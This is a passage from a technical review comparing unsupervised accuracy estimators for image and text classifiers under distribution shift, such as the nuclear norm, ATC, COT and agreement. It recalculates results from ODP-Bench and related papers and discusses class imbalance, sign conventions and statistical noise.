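| Class transport distance | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.931 | 0.875 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.862 | 0.788 | 0.886 | 0.899 |
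| MaNo | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.935 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| ATC | 0.902 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.985 | 0.877 | 0.891 |
| Average confidence | 0.891 | 0.772 | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| DoC | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.874 | 0.953 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Negative entropy | 0.888 | 0.769 | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| Class entropy | 0.952 | 0.641 | 0.873 | 0.851 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| Average energy | 0.884 | 0.796 | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0.771 | 0.795 |

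After the recalculation, the top four stay in the same order, but class entropy drops from fifth place to eleventh. This weakens the paper's claim that dispersity scores are more consistent across architectures than confidence scores. The claim holds for class transport distance, but class entropy has the lowest R² on the bird images.

DoC and average confidence nearly tie because, for a single classifier, they differ only by a constant and so rank the test sets in the same order. Their R² values differ only because Deng and colleagues apply the probit transformation before fitting the line. A one-model test therefore can't show whether DoC's correction for overconfidence is useful.

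The nuclear norm's main advantage in these tests is consistency. Its lowest R² across 16 results, one for each classifier in each group, is 0.964. ATC's R² is above 0.95 in ten of the 16, but it falls to 0.461 for ResNet-101 on the bird images and 0.409 for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C. Someone with one unlabeled dataset can't tell whether a score will do badly for their classifier, so a reliable score may be more useful than one that is sometimes slightly better.

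ATC was the best score for all five classifiers on ImageNet-3D. Its lead over the nuclear norm was small (an average R² of 0.985 against 0.975), but it shows that adding a measure of dispersity doesn't always help. Four of the six ImageNet-3D corruptions are kinds of blur, so this result covers a narrow range of shifts.

Deng and colleagues had proposed the nuclear norm for this purpose two years earlier, so its first place needs support from other researchers. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), none of whom wrote the nuclear norm papers, provide some in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*. They measured an average R² for the nuclear norm of 0.977 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and 0.968 on corrupted images from 200 ImageNet classes. Their own score, GdScore, did better, with 0.991 and 0.976. GdScore measures how strongly one training step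 on the target data would change the classifier's last layer. The labels for this step are the classifier's own predictions where its confidence is above 0.5 and random classes elsewhere.

### Where natural test sets fall

Deng and colleagues added six natural test sets to their ImageNet plots: the three versions of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of objects, and ObjectNet contains objects photographed from varied viewpoints against varied backgrounds. They report that the natural sets lay near the line fitted on corruptions when the nuclear norm was used, but that ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet deviated from it with ATC and DoC. On CIFAR-10 and the bird images, the other scores tended to underestimate accuracy on the hardest sets.

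It is unclear whether the nuclear norm works well on ObjectNet. In the main text of *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, Deng and colleagues describe this test set as very close to the line, but in the appendix they call it "always off the linear line". They explain that classifiers often misclassify its images with high confidence, which raises the nuclear norm. A user would therefore overestimate the accuracy. The wrong predictions apparently cover enough different classes that measuring dispersity doesn't reveal the errors.

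The evidence from natural sets is also limited. Across CIFAR-10, the birds and ImageNet, the two papers use ten natural sets, three of which are versions of ImageNet-V2. They show the results as scatter plots without giving the errors in percentage points, so a reader can't compare them with the errors for distance and rotation in the earlier table. ImageNet-R and ObjectNet share only 200 and 113 classes with ImageNet. Deng and colleagues restricted the classifier's outputs to these classes but fitted the line to corrupted sets with all 1,000.

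A further check in the 2023 paper used 200 new synthetic sets, each combining three random corruptions from ten kinds that look unlike the original ones. For a small CIFAR-10 network, these sets lay around the old line for all four scores tested, and the nuclear norm gave the most accurate estimates where the network's accuracy was low. This is evidence that the line holds for other kinds of image corruption, but not that it holds for newly collected photographs.

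The two papers by Xie and colleagues report R² on natural style shifts, where the methods rank very differently than on corruptions. The table compares R² on corruptions with R² on the styles in OfficeHome and PACS, averaged over three network designs.

| Score | CIFAR-10-C | OfficeHome | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.849 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.874 | 0.601 | 0.548 |
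| ATC | 0.926 | 0.480 | 0.486 |
| COT | 0.987 | 0.829 | 0.857 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.995 | 0.730 | 0.609 |
| MaNo | 0.996 | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| GdScore | 0.970 | 0.837 | – |

Rotation is the worst of these scores on CIFAR-10-C but does better than the nuclear norm on both natural collections. Its R² hardly changes between columns, while ATC's falls by almost half. So a high R² on corruptions is weak evidence that a score will work when the image style changes.

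These results on natural shifts also have problems. For OfficeHome, Xie and colleagues trained a separate network on each style, so each R² pools several networks, apparently over only 12 pairs of training and test styles. Their formula for the nuclear norm in the GdScore paper omits the division that makes test sets of different sizes comparable. The omission wouldn't affect comparisons between corrupted copies of one test set, which are all the same size, but the styles in these collections differ in size. If their code follows the formula, the omission explains some of the nuclear norm's poor performance.

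### What happens when the classes are unbalanced

Because corruptions leave the class mix unchanged, Deng and colleagues also made unbalanced versions of ImageNet-C in which class sizes decline exponentially. The imbalance ratio is the size of the rarest class divided by the size of the most common one. They tested one classifier, a vision transformer, at ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They fitted each line on balanced sets and checked whether the unbalanced sets followed it.

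At every ratio, average confidence and DoC worked well, while class entropy and class transport distance worked poorly. The scores that combine confidence with dispersity (the nuclear norm, COT, SoftmaxCorr and information maximization) were useful at 0.4 and above but unreliable at 0.1 and 0.2. In the 2023 version of the experiment, ATC was also more stable than the nuclear norm and information maximization at those two ratios.

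The formulas explain most of this pattern. A classifier that labels every image correctly with 100% confidence has 100% accuracy whatever the class mix, so any change in a score as m falls is an error. The table gives the values for 1,000 classes whose sizes decline exponentially.

| Imbalance ratio m | Average confidence | Class transport distance | Class entropy | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
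| 1 (balanced) | 100% | 0% | 6.91 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 3% | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 11% | 6.87 | 0.991 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 19% | 6.81 | 0.974 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 27% | 6.71 | 0.950 |

Average confidence doesn't change when class sizes become unequal, because it averages scores computed separately for each image. In practice, an unbalanced set may contain more images from hard classes, but confidence and accuracy should then fall together. Class transport distance rises quickly because it counts any departure from equal class sizes as a sign of failure.

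The nuclear norm reacts more slowly because of a square root. When all predictions are certain, its singular values are the square roots of the numbers of predictions in each class. If class j receives a share πⱼ of the predictions, the score is

nuclear norm = (√π₁ + … + √πₖ) / √k

Taking square roots shrinks the differences between large and small classes, so the score loses less than 1% at a ratio of 0.4 but 5% at 0.1.

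Deng and colleagues compute COT with equal class proportions, so for this perfect classifier at a ratio of 0.1 it would estimate 27% error, the same as class transport distance. Imbalance inflates COT less when the classifier is unsure, because reassigning an image from its most likely class to an almost equally likely one adds little to the estimate. In information maximization, the class mix doesn't directly affect the entropy of individual predictions, so the score probably stays useful when the imbalance is mild.

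A ratio of 0.1 is still far from the worst case. The Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert target sets described earlier contain only one true class, so their ratio is zero.

Someone who knows or can estimate the target's class proportions can correct for them. In the 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues tried a simple correction that replaces the number of classes k in the nuclear norm's denominator with

k′ = k − 80 · (1 − r)

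where r is the estimated size of the ten rarest classes relative to the ten most common. With 1,000 classes and r = 0.1, k′ is 928, and the perfect classifier's score rises from 0.950 to 0.986. The correction also improved the fit on their unbalanced ImageNet-C sets. However, they chose the constant 80 by experiment on ImageNet, and choosing a new constant for another dataset would probably require labeled, unbalanced test sets.

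## A test of ten estimators on 29 shifted datasets

A hospital choosing among tumor detectors needs evidence from tests on many models. *ODP-Bench*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, is an unusually broad test of this kind. In it, Yu and colleagues use ten estimators to rank pools of classifiers on 29 target datasets. They propose no estimator of their own, so they had no reason to favor any of the ten.

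### The models and the estimators

The benchmark provides 1,444 trained classifiers, although the counts in its list of datasets add up to 1,453. Nearly every pool of classifiers includes several network designs.

| Target data | Models ranked per target | How the models differ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10, STL-10 | 57 | 19 designs, three seeds each |
| CIFAR-100-C | 108 | 36 designs, three seeds each |
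| ImageNet-C, TinyImageNet-C, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Vid, ObjectNet | 109 | Public classifiers from the Torchvision library |
| iWildCam, FMoW, Camelyon17, RxRx1 | 90 | 30 designs |
| Amazon, CivilComments | 39 and 30 | Text classifiers |
| PACS, OfficeHome, DomainNet, NICO++, VLCS, TerraInc | 30 | Two designs, three kinds of pretraining, five seeds |
| Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert | 30 | Two designs, three kinds of pretraining, five seeds |

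CINIC-10 adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to the classes of CIFAR-10, and STL-10 is a separate collection that shares nine of those classes. ImageNet-Vid consists of video frames. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and TerraInc has wildlife photographs from four camera locations. In Amazon, the classifier predicts a review's star rating. For collections such as PACS, where each style is used as the target in turn, Yu and colleagues compute Spearman's ρ for each target and average the results.

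The ten estimators are ATC, DoC, COT, COTT, the nuclear norm, MaNo, MDE, the dispersion score, neighborhood invariance and agreement. Yu and colleagues left out methods that require training additional networks, so the benchmark does not cover rotation prediction, projection norm or self-training ensembles. They ran neighborhood invariance only on images, because it is less obvious how to alter a text without changing its class.

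Two of the ten estimators may differ from their original versions. For agreement, Yu and colleagues cite the line-based method of Baek and colleagues, but they explain its results with the equality that plain agreement relies on. They describe DoC as the difference between average confidence on the target and source data, whereas the original formula also includes source accuracy. Without source accuracy, DoC measures a model's drop in accuracy rather than its accuracy on the target data, so a model that fell from 90% to 75% would rank below one that fell from 60% to 55%. If their code follows the description, their DoC results apply only to this reduced version.

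### Average results

Yu and colleagues average their results by dataset but not by estimator, so the table gives averages by estimator, calculated from their full results. It separates the three target sets that each contain a single subgroup (Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert), because several estimators behave very differently on them. The last column counts the datasets on which ρ is above 0.7, the benchmark's definition of "effective".

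| Estimator | All 29 datasets | 4 corrupted | 22 natural | 3 single-subgroup | Datasets with ρ above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 19 |
| Agreement | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 20 |
| COTT | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.73 | −0.85 | 18 |
| Neighborhood invariance (27 datasets) | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.59 | −0.32 | 15 |
| Dispersion score | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 7 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 7 |
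| COT | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.45 | −0.89 | 7 |
| MaNo | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 4 |
| DoC | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 5 |
| MDE | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.36 | 0.07 | 0 |

ATC and agreement perform about equally well. Agreement has the higher ρ on 18 datasets and ATC on ten, but agreement fails more badly, with a lowest ρ of −0.637 compared with −0.095 for ATC. ATC is the only one of the ten estimators that never ranks the models in strongly reversed order, which matters a lot when the result can't be checked. Without the single-subgroup sets, COTT has the highest average (0.76, against 0.74 for agreement and 0.73 for ATC).

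The nuclear norm and MaNo had an R² or ρ near 1 in many one-model tests, but here they rank in or near the lower half. This may be partly because they don't use source labels. ATC, COTT and the line-based form of agreement all start from a model's accuracy on source data, which is often a good guide to its rank on target data. On ImageNet-V2, where Recht and colleagues had already found that the order of the models barely changes, these three have a ρ of at least 0.986, compared with 0.260 for the nuclear norm and 0.149 for MaNo.

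COT and COTT differ only in COTT's threshold, which also corrects for differences in overconfidence between models. Adding the threshold raises ρ on ImageNet-V2 from 0.357 to 0.986.

The benchmark doesn't report how well source accuracy alone would rank the models. This omission matters because a hospital with source labels could already rank models that way. On ImageNet-V2, source accuracy would probably do about as well as the best estimators. On other datasets, it's unclear how much of the lead held by ATC, agreement and COTT comes from using the target data.

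### The sign of the energy score

MDE has a negative ρ on 23 of the 29 datasets, which seems to be mostly a matter of sign convention. MDE as Peng and colleagues define it can't be negative, but the scores in Yu and colleagues' scatter plot for the art paintings in PACS appear to run from about −2.160 to −2.143. Yu and colleagues therefore probably reversed the sign before ranking the models. Peng and colleagues report a positive correlation, with a ρ between 0.985 and 0.992 for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, although their theory ties MDE to the classification loss, which would suggest a negative one. They convert MDE into accuracy with a fitted line, which works with either sign.

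Reversing the sign again gives MDE an average ρ of 0.34, level with MaNo, and makes it effective on five datasets. It also changes the dataset averages, because Yu and colleagues include the negative values without reversing them. The average for CIFAR-10-C rises from 0.746 to 0.912, and the average for CheXpert falls from −0.248 to −0.355.

Reversing MDE's sign also changes one of the benchmark's smaller conclusions. Yu and colleagues retrained the PACS classifiers with four methods designed to help networks cope with shifts, and report that the estimators then rank models slightly better on average. With the sign reversed, the average is 0.700 for ordinary training, 0.757 for Mixup (which trains on blends of two images), 0.738 for RSC, 0.695 for SWAD and 0.693 for CORAL, so only Mixup and RSC still show an improvement. The effect on individual estimators can be much larger. Mixup raised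 COT's ρ from 0.498 to 0.804, and RSC raised MaNo's from 0.489 to 0.788. Agreement did slightly worse with all four methods than with ordinary training.

A sign convention doesn't fully explain these results, though. Reversing the sign would make ρ −0.535 on CheXpert and −0.496 on CivilComments, so neither sign suits every dataset. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that MDE sometimes does poorly when classes are unbalanced, and the CheXpert target set contains only one class.

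### Synthetic and natural shifts

Yu and colleagues conclude that most estimators do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The next table gives the ρ they report for ten of the datasets, with values above 0.7 in bold. NI stands for neighborhood invariance.

| Target data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | NI | Dispersion score | Nuclear norm | COT | MaNo | DoC | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
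| CIFAR-10-C | **0.951** | **0.991** | **0.990** | **0.818** | **0.903** | **0.934** | **0.980** | **0.836** | **0.884** | −0.832 |
| ImageNet-C | **0.933** | **0.933** | **0.839** | **0.790** | 0.581 | 0.596 | 0.583 | 0.453 | 0.556 | −0.506 |
| ImageNet-V2 | **0.993** | **0.996** | **0.986** | **0.845** | 0.323 | 0.260 | 0.357 | 0.149 | **0.958** | −0.216 |
| FMoW | **0.964** | **0.859** | **0.955** | 0.299 | 0.678 | **0.716** | 0.681 | −0.305 | 0.172 | −0.674 |
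| iWildCam | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.540 | 0.273 | 0.103 | 0.190 | 0.023 | 0.341 | 0.012 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 | −0.513 | **0.747** | 0.632 | **0.796** | 0.056 | −0.506 | 0.315 |
| TerraInc | 0.370 | 0.422 | −0.062 | 0.355 | 0.438 | 0.440 | −0.122 | −0.067 | 0.282 | −0.482 |
| CivilComments | **0.806** | **0.818** | 0.537 | – | −0.850 | −0.779 | −0.350 | 0.454 | −0.096 | 0.496 |
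| CelebA | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0.027 | 0.602 | 0.498 | −0.922 | 0.463 | 0.369 | −0.350 |
| CheXpert | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 | −0.786 | **0.782** | 0.327 | −0.786 | −0.472 | −0.752 | 0.535 |

The conclusion holds on average, since every estimator's average correlation is weaker on the 22 natural sets than on the four corrupted ones. But "generally fail" is too strong for the best estimators. ATC and agreement are each effective on 16 of the 22 natural sets, and COTT on 14. The phrase is a much better description of MaNo, which is effective on only two.

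The kind of shift is also a poor predictor of whether estimators succeed on an individual dataset. NICO++ has a natural shift, and nine of the ten estimators are effective on it, or all ten if MDE's sign is reversed. Only four are effective on ImageNet-C, and only two on TinyImageNet-C. TinyImageNet-C may be harder partly because its images are only 64 pixels wide, so the ImageNet classifiers are tested on low resolution as well as corruption.

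Comparing datasets within one pool of models removes differences between the models, but the result depends on the pool. Among the 57 CIFAR-10 networks, every estimator except neighborhood invariance has a stronger correlation on CIFAR-10-C than on any of the four natural sets. Small test sets can't fully explain this, because the estimators do no better on CINIC-10, which has 70,000 images, than on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which have about 2,000 per version.

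The order is often reversed among the 109 ImageNet classifiers. Nine of the ten estimators have a stronger correlation on ObjectNet, with its odd viewpoints and backgrounds, than on ImageNet-C.

Estimators also vary widely in how well they handle different natural shifts. Among six collections whose model pools were built the same way, nine estimators are effective on NICO++, five each on OfficeHome and PACS, two on DomainNet, one on VLCS and none on TerraInc. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because its background changes are mostly covariate shift, with little concept shift. They also note that results get worse as styles become more varied, from the four styles of PACS and OfficeHome to the six of DomainNet. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much of each kind of shift a dataset contains.

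No estimator is effective on either wildlife camera dataset, TerraInc or iWildCam. The mix of animals differs from camera to camera, which would hurt COT and COTT in particular. COTT has a ρ of 0.618 on iWildCam and −0.062 on TerraInc, so an estimator that is fairly useful on one wildlife dataset can be useless on another. An ecologist choosing among classifiers for a new camera has little reason to trust any of the ten.

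On the tumor patches of Camelyon17, the estimators that usually rank highest do badly. Agreement has a ρ of −0.637 across 90 detectors, so a hospital that used it to choose a detector would probably pick one that was worse than average. COT has the highest ρ, at 0.796, followed by the dispersion score.

This pattern would make sense if the worst detectors put nearly all of the new hospital's patches in one class. They would then agree with each other and give the same answer for altered copies of a patch, so agreement and neighborhood invariance would both produce high accuracy estimates. COT would correctly produce low ones, because half the patches contain tumor.

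CivilComments is nearly the reverse. Agreement and ATC both have a ρ above 0.8, while the nuclear norm has −0.779 and the dispersion score −0.850. Toxic comments are probably a minority in this data, so a classifier that wrongly flags many harmless comments would spread its predictions more evenly and get a better nuclear norm. (Yu and colleagues count three effective estimators for CivilComments and for Amazon, but their results show only two for each, ATC and agreement.)

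On the satellite images of FMoW, COTT ranks 90 models with a ρ of 0.955, although its accuracy estimates for this dataset were poor in the tests by Li and colleagues. The two tests used different models, but both results are possible if COTT's estimates are off by a similar amount for every model.

### Severity

The corrupted datasets also differ in how badly the images are damaged. To save computation, Yu and colleagues used only the harshest of the five severity levels for ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C in their main results, but they included all five for the CIFAR sets. This may partly explain why nine estimators were effective on CIFAR-10-C and only four on ImageNet-C.

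A separate test supports this explanation. Yu and colleagues ran neighborhood invariance at each severity level and found that its ρ falls as the damage increases, down to 0.790 on ImageNet-C and 0.530 on TinyImageNet-C at the fifth level. They infer that estimators work better on smaller shifts, but they tested only one estimator, and the drop may be specific to it. Neighborhood invariance alters each image further, and cropping or recoloring a badly damaged image may change a good model's prediction almost as often as a bad model's.

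Yu and colleagues point out that the size of the shift can't be the only factor, since NICO++ and ObjectNet are also far from their training data and many estimators work well on them.

### Agreement without calibration

Plain agreement relies on calibration for its accuracy estimates, but it ranked models well on two datasets where calibration was poor. Yu and colleagues measured class-aggregated calibration error, which compares the probabilities that networks give to the classes with how often those classes are correct. The error was much higher on the art images of ImageNet-R than on ordinary ImageNet images, and much higher again on the cell images of RxRx1. Agreement still ranked the models better on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, with a ρ of 0.979 against 0.926.

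Agreement may have overstated every model's accuracy on RxRx1 by about the same amount, which would leave their ranking unchanged. Baek and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since correcting agreement with a fitted line removed nearly all of its error on that dataset. If Yu and colleagues used the line-based method, their result is less surprising, since that method does not assume calibration.

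Given this finding, poor calibration alone isn't a good reason to reject agreement as a way of ranking models. But the finding covers only two datasets, with different pools of models, so it doesn't establish that calibration is irrelevant.

### Why the single-subgroup sets cause failures

The three single-subgroup sets have the lowest average ρ in the benchmark. Yu and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations, the misleading cues that networks pick up from training data, such as a person's sex in CelebA. In that training set, 94% of the blond people are women, according to group counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024). A network that relies on sex as a cue will classify many blond men as "not blond" with high confidence. Average confidence and agreement can then both be high even though most predictions are wrong.

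To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues used the PACS images of one category at a time as the target set. Each of these sets also contains a single class but lacks a strong misleading cue. They tested only five estimators, none of which needs a variety of classes. The table compares averages calculated from their results.

| Estimator | All PACS categories together | One PACS category at a time | Three single-subgroup sets |
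|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Neighborhood invariance | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.32 |
| ATC | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| DoC | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| MaNo | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

A single-class target set did little or no harm to agreement, neighborhood invariance, ATC and DoC, so something else must explain their failure on the subgroup sets. A spurious correlation is the most likely cause. However, the check did not include COT, COTT or the nuclear norm, the estimators that a single class should affect most.

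COT and COTT fail for a much simpler reason. Lu and colleagues assume that the class proportions stay about the same, but here they change completely. About 15% of the people in CelebA's validation set are blond, while everyone in the target set is. COT therefore counts any "blond" predictions beyond about 15% of the total as errors, even though they are correct. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that including COT and COTT on these sets may be unfair, and say they did so to find the methods' limits.

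The effect is easy to calculate for a classifier that is certain of every prediction. Its accuracy on the blond men is the share of them it calls blond. If that share is 15%, COT finds a perfect match and estimates 100% accuracy. Above 15%, each additional correct prediction lowers the estimate.

| True accuracy on blond men | Average confidence | COT's estimated accuracy | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
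| 15% | 100% | 100% | 0.926 |
| 25% | 100% | 90% | 0.966 |
| 41% | 100% | 74% | 0.996 |
| 60% | 100% | 55% | 0.995 |
| 88% | 100% | 27% | 0.908 |

The accuracies of 41% and 88% come from real networks trained by Sagawa and colleagues. Standard training gave 41.1% on this group, and a method that minimizes the loss on the worst group and stops training early gave 88.3%. If both networks were fully certain, COT would estimate 74% accuracy for the worse one and 27% for the better one. In the benchmark, COT has a ρ of −0.922 on CelebA and −0.960 on Waterbirds, close to a perfectly reversed order.

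The nuclear norm rises with accuracy up to 50% in this example and falls afterward. That may explain its ρ of 0.498 on CelebA, where most networks with standard training classify fewer than half of the blond men correctly. If so, the correlation is positive only because these models are so inaccurate, and it would be negative among models that classify more than half correctly.

A user who knew that the target set held only one class wouldn't need an estimator, because the accuracy is the share of predictions in that class. In practice, a shifted dataset is more likely to have an unusual mix of classes than a single one. Estimating that mix first might help, and Deng and colleagues suggest it as future work.

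### How much of this is noise

The CelebA target set has only 180 portraits, so the measured accuracies have a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points near 50% accuracy. The benchmark may therefore rank two models in the wrong order if their true accuracies differ by only a few points, which would lower even a perfect estimator's ρ. Such mistakes are somewhat less likely than the standard error alone would imply, because all the models classify the same portraits and tend to misclassify the same ones.

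ρ is also uncertain because it is computed over a limited number of models. If an estimator's scores were unrelated to accuracy, ρ over n independent models would have a standard error of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.19 for 30 models and 0.10 for 109. Values between about −0.37 and 0.37 on CelebA are therefore compatible with no relation, including those for agreement (0.162), neighborhood invariance (0.027) and MDE (−0.350).

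The 30 models also aren't fully independent, because they are six combinations of network design and pretraining, each trained with five seeds. If the five seeds behaved almost identically, there would be only six independent points and the standard error would be about 0.45. The dispersion score's 0.602 on CelebA would then be weak evidence that it works on such data. COT's strongly negative values are more convincing, because they occur on all three single-subgroup sets and follow from how the method works.

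## Why the same estimator scores differently in different studies

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that ATC ranks candidate models better than the nuclear norm does. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (October 2025), Deng and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test. The nuclear norm had the highest average ρ (0.883), followed by COT (0.848) and SoftmaxCorr (0.845), while ATC had 0.760. The two studies share 11 target datasets, which helps narrow down why their results differ.

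### The other many-model test

Deng and colleagues ranked models on 13 target sets, divided into three groups. Their ImageNet pool had 180 classifiers from TIMM, a public library of image models, and 90 zero-shot vision-language models, which classify images without training on ImageNet's labels. The CIFAR-10 pool had 65 networks. For the field data, they used 45 tumor detectors on Camelyon17, 66 classifiers on iWildCam and public checkpoints on DomainNet.

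The table gives the average ρ in each group, recalculated from the individual results. The last column is the mean of the three groups. Its values match the paper's except for class transport distance and average energy, for which the paper has 0.781 and 0.416.

| Score | ImageNet (6 sets) | CIFAR-10 (4 sets) | Field data (3 sets) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
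| COT | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.848 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.949 | 0.886 | 0.701 | 0.845 |
| Class transport distance | 0.649 | 0.907 | 0.761 | 0.772 |
| ATC | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 | 0.760 |
| DoC | 0.936 | 0.754 | 0.547 | 0.746 |
| Information maximization | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.421 | 0.677 |
| MaNo | 0.801 | 0.623 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| Average confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| Negative entropy | 0.665 | 0.554 | 0.523 | 0.580 |
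| Class entropy | 0.485 | 0.836 | 0.266 | 0.529 |
| Average energy | 0.290 | 0.441 | 0.390 | 0.374 |

ATC has a higher ρ than the nuclear norm on seven of the 13 sets. It falls behind overall because its ρ is only 0.220 on CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest Gaussian noise and 0.111 on Camelyon17. Over the other 11 sets, weighted equally, ATC averages 0.92 and the nuclear norm 0.90. The nuclear norm has no comparable failure, and its lowest ρ is 0.727. Class entropy, which measures only the spread of predictions, drops to −0.415 on iWildCam and −0.554 on ImageNet-A.

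(Four of the confidence scores, including ATC, have exactly the same ρ on CIFAR-10.1 as on CIFAR-10.2. These are different images, so one set of figures may be a copying error.)

### The shared datasets

The next table compares the two studies on the datasets they share. D stands for Deng and colleagues and Y for Yu and colleagues.

| Target data | ATC, D | ATC, Y | Nuclear norm, D | Nuclear norm, Y | COT, D | COT, Y | MaNo, D | MaNo, Y |
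|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.939 | 0.260 | 0.828 | 0.357 | 0.566 | 0.149 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.975 | 0.500 | 0.951 | 0.582 | 0.834 | 0.343 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.950 | 0.742 | 0.942 | 0.325 | 0.872 | 0.404 | 0.898 | 0.414 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.828 | 0.503 | 0.839 | 0.135 | 0.757 | 0.122 | 0.781 | 0.209 |
| ObjectNet | 0.962 | 0.794 | 0.952 | 0.674 | 0.917 | 0.706 | 0.896 | 0.672 |
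| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.992 | 0.717 | 0.879 | 0.526 | 0.867 | 0.556 | 0.827 | 0.524 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.992 | 0.780 | 0.885 | 0.511 | 0.872 | 0.541 | 0.825 | 0.511 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.949 | 0.706 | 0.727 | 0.318 | 0.705 | 0.423 | 0.654 | 0.320 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.111 | 0.296 | 0.772 | 0.632 | 0.682 | 0.796 | 0.175 | 0.056 |
| DomainNet | 0.706 | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.563 | 0.896 | 0.601 | 0.623 | 0.624 |
| iWildCam | 0.835 | 0.669 | 0.876 | 0.103 | 0.864 | 0.190 | 0.931 | 0.023 |
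| Average | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

Deng and colleagues' value is higher in 40 of the 44 pairs. ATC's average differs by 0.12 between the studies, and the nuclear norm's by 0.47. The ranking of these two methods differs less. ATC ranks above the nuclear norm in both studies on seven of the datasets, and below it in both on Camelyon17. Their order changes between studies only on ImageNet-A, DomainNet and iWildCam.

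### Which models are in the pool

Differences in training could explain much of the gap on the ImageNet sets. Yu and colleagues took their classifiers from the Torchvision library, which offers two sets of weights for many network designs. The older weights come from plain training, and the newer ones from a longer recipe that includes label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing typically trains a network to give the correct class a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. Both tend to lower confidence, although the newer weights are usually more accurate.

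Suppose the older version of a network is 70% accurate on the target data with 78% average confidence, and the newer version is 75% accurate with 50% average confidence. COT would probably rank the newer version lower, because COT's estimate can't exceed average confidence. ATC fits a separate threshold for each network, which largely cancels a difference in confidence that also appears on the source data. This would explain why ATC and COTT, the two estimators with such a threshold, did so much better than COT, the nuclear norm and MaNo in Yu and colleagues' test on ImageNet-V2.

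This explanation is an inference, since neither study separates models by training recipe. It is also incomplete, because TIMM includes many models trained with label smoothing and mixup, and the nuclear norm still reached 0.939 there. Related evidence comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs that belong to none of the known classes, which often uses scores based on confidence or logits. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that success depended strongly on the combination of detection method and training strategy. Detection improved with accuracy up to a plainly trained ResNet-50 at 76.19%, then got worse among more accurate models. Yu and colleagues have published their models and code, so splitting the Torchvision pool by recipe would be a fairly easy way to test the explanation.

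The zero-shot models are less likely to explain the nuclear norm's score. On ImageNet-R, Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm, COT and SoftmaxCorr followed accuracy closely among both zero-shot models and ordinary classifiers. MaNo was less consistent, particularly among the ordinary classifiers, so the zero-shot models may have raised its ρ.

Training recipes can't easily explain the gap on CIFAR-10, because both teams trained their networks with code from the same public repository. Yet ATC has a ρ of 0.992 on CIFAR-10.1 in one study and 0.717 in the other. A difference in how widely the models' accuracies vary could produce such a gap. If accuracies have a standard deviation of s and an estimator makes unrelated errors with a standard deviation of e, then

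correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

If an estimator has errors of 1 point, its estimates have a correlation of 0.97 with the true accuracies when those accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, but only 0.71 when the standard deviation is 1 point. Yu and colleagues' pool contains each design three times with different seeds, and networks that differ only in seed usually have very similar accuracies. Deng and colleagues' plot for CIFAR-10.1 also includes vision-language models, according to its caption, although their description of the pool mentions only the 65 networks. If the correlations also include the vision-language models, the accuracies probably vary more.

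### Which images and which measure of success

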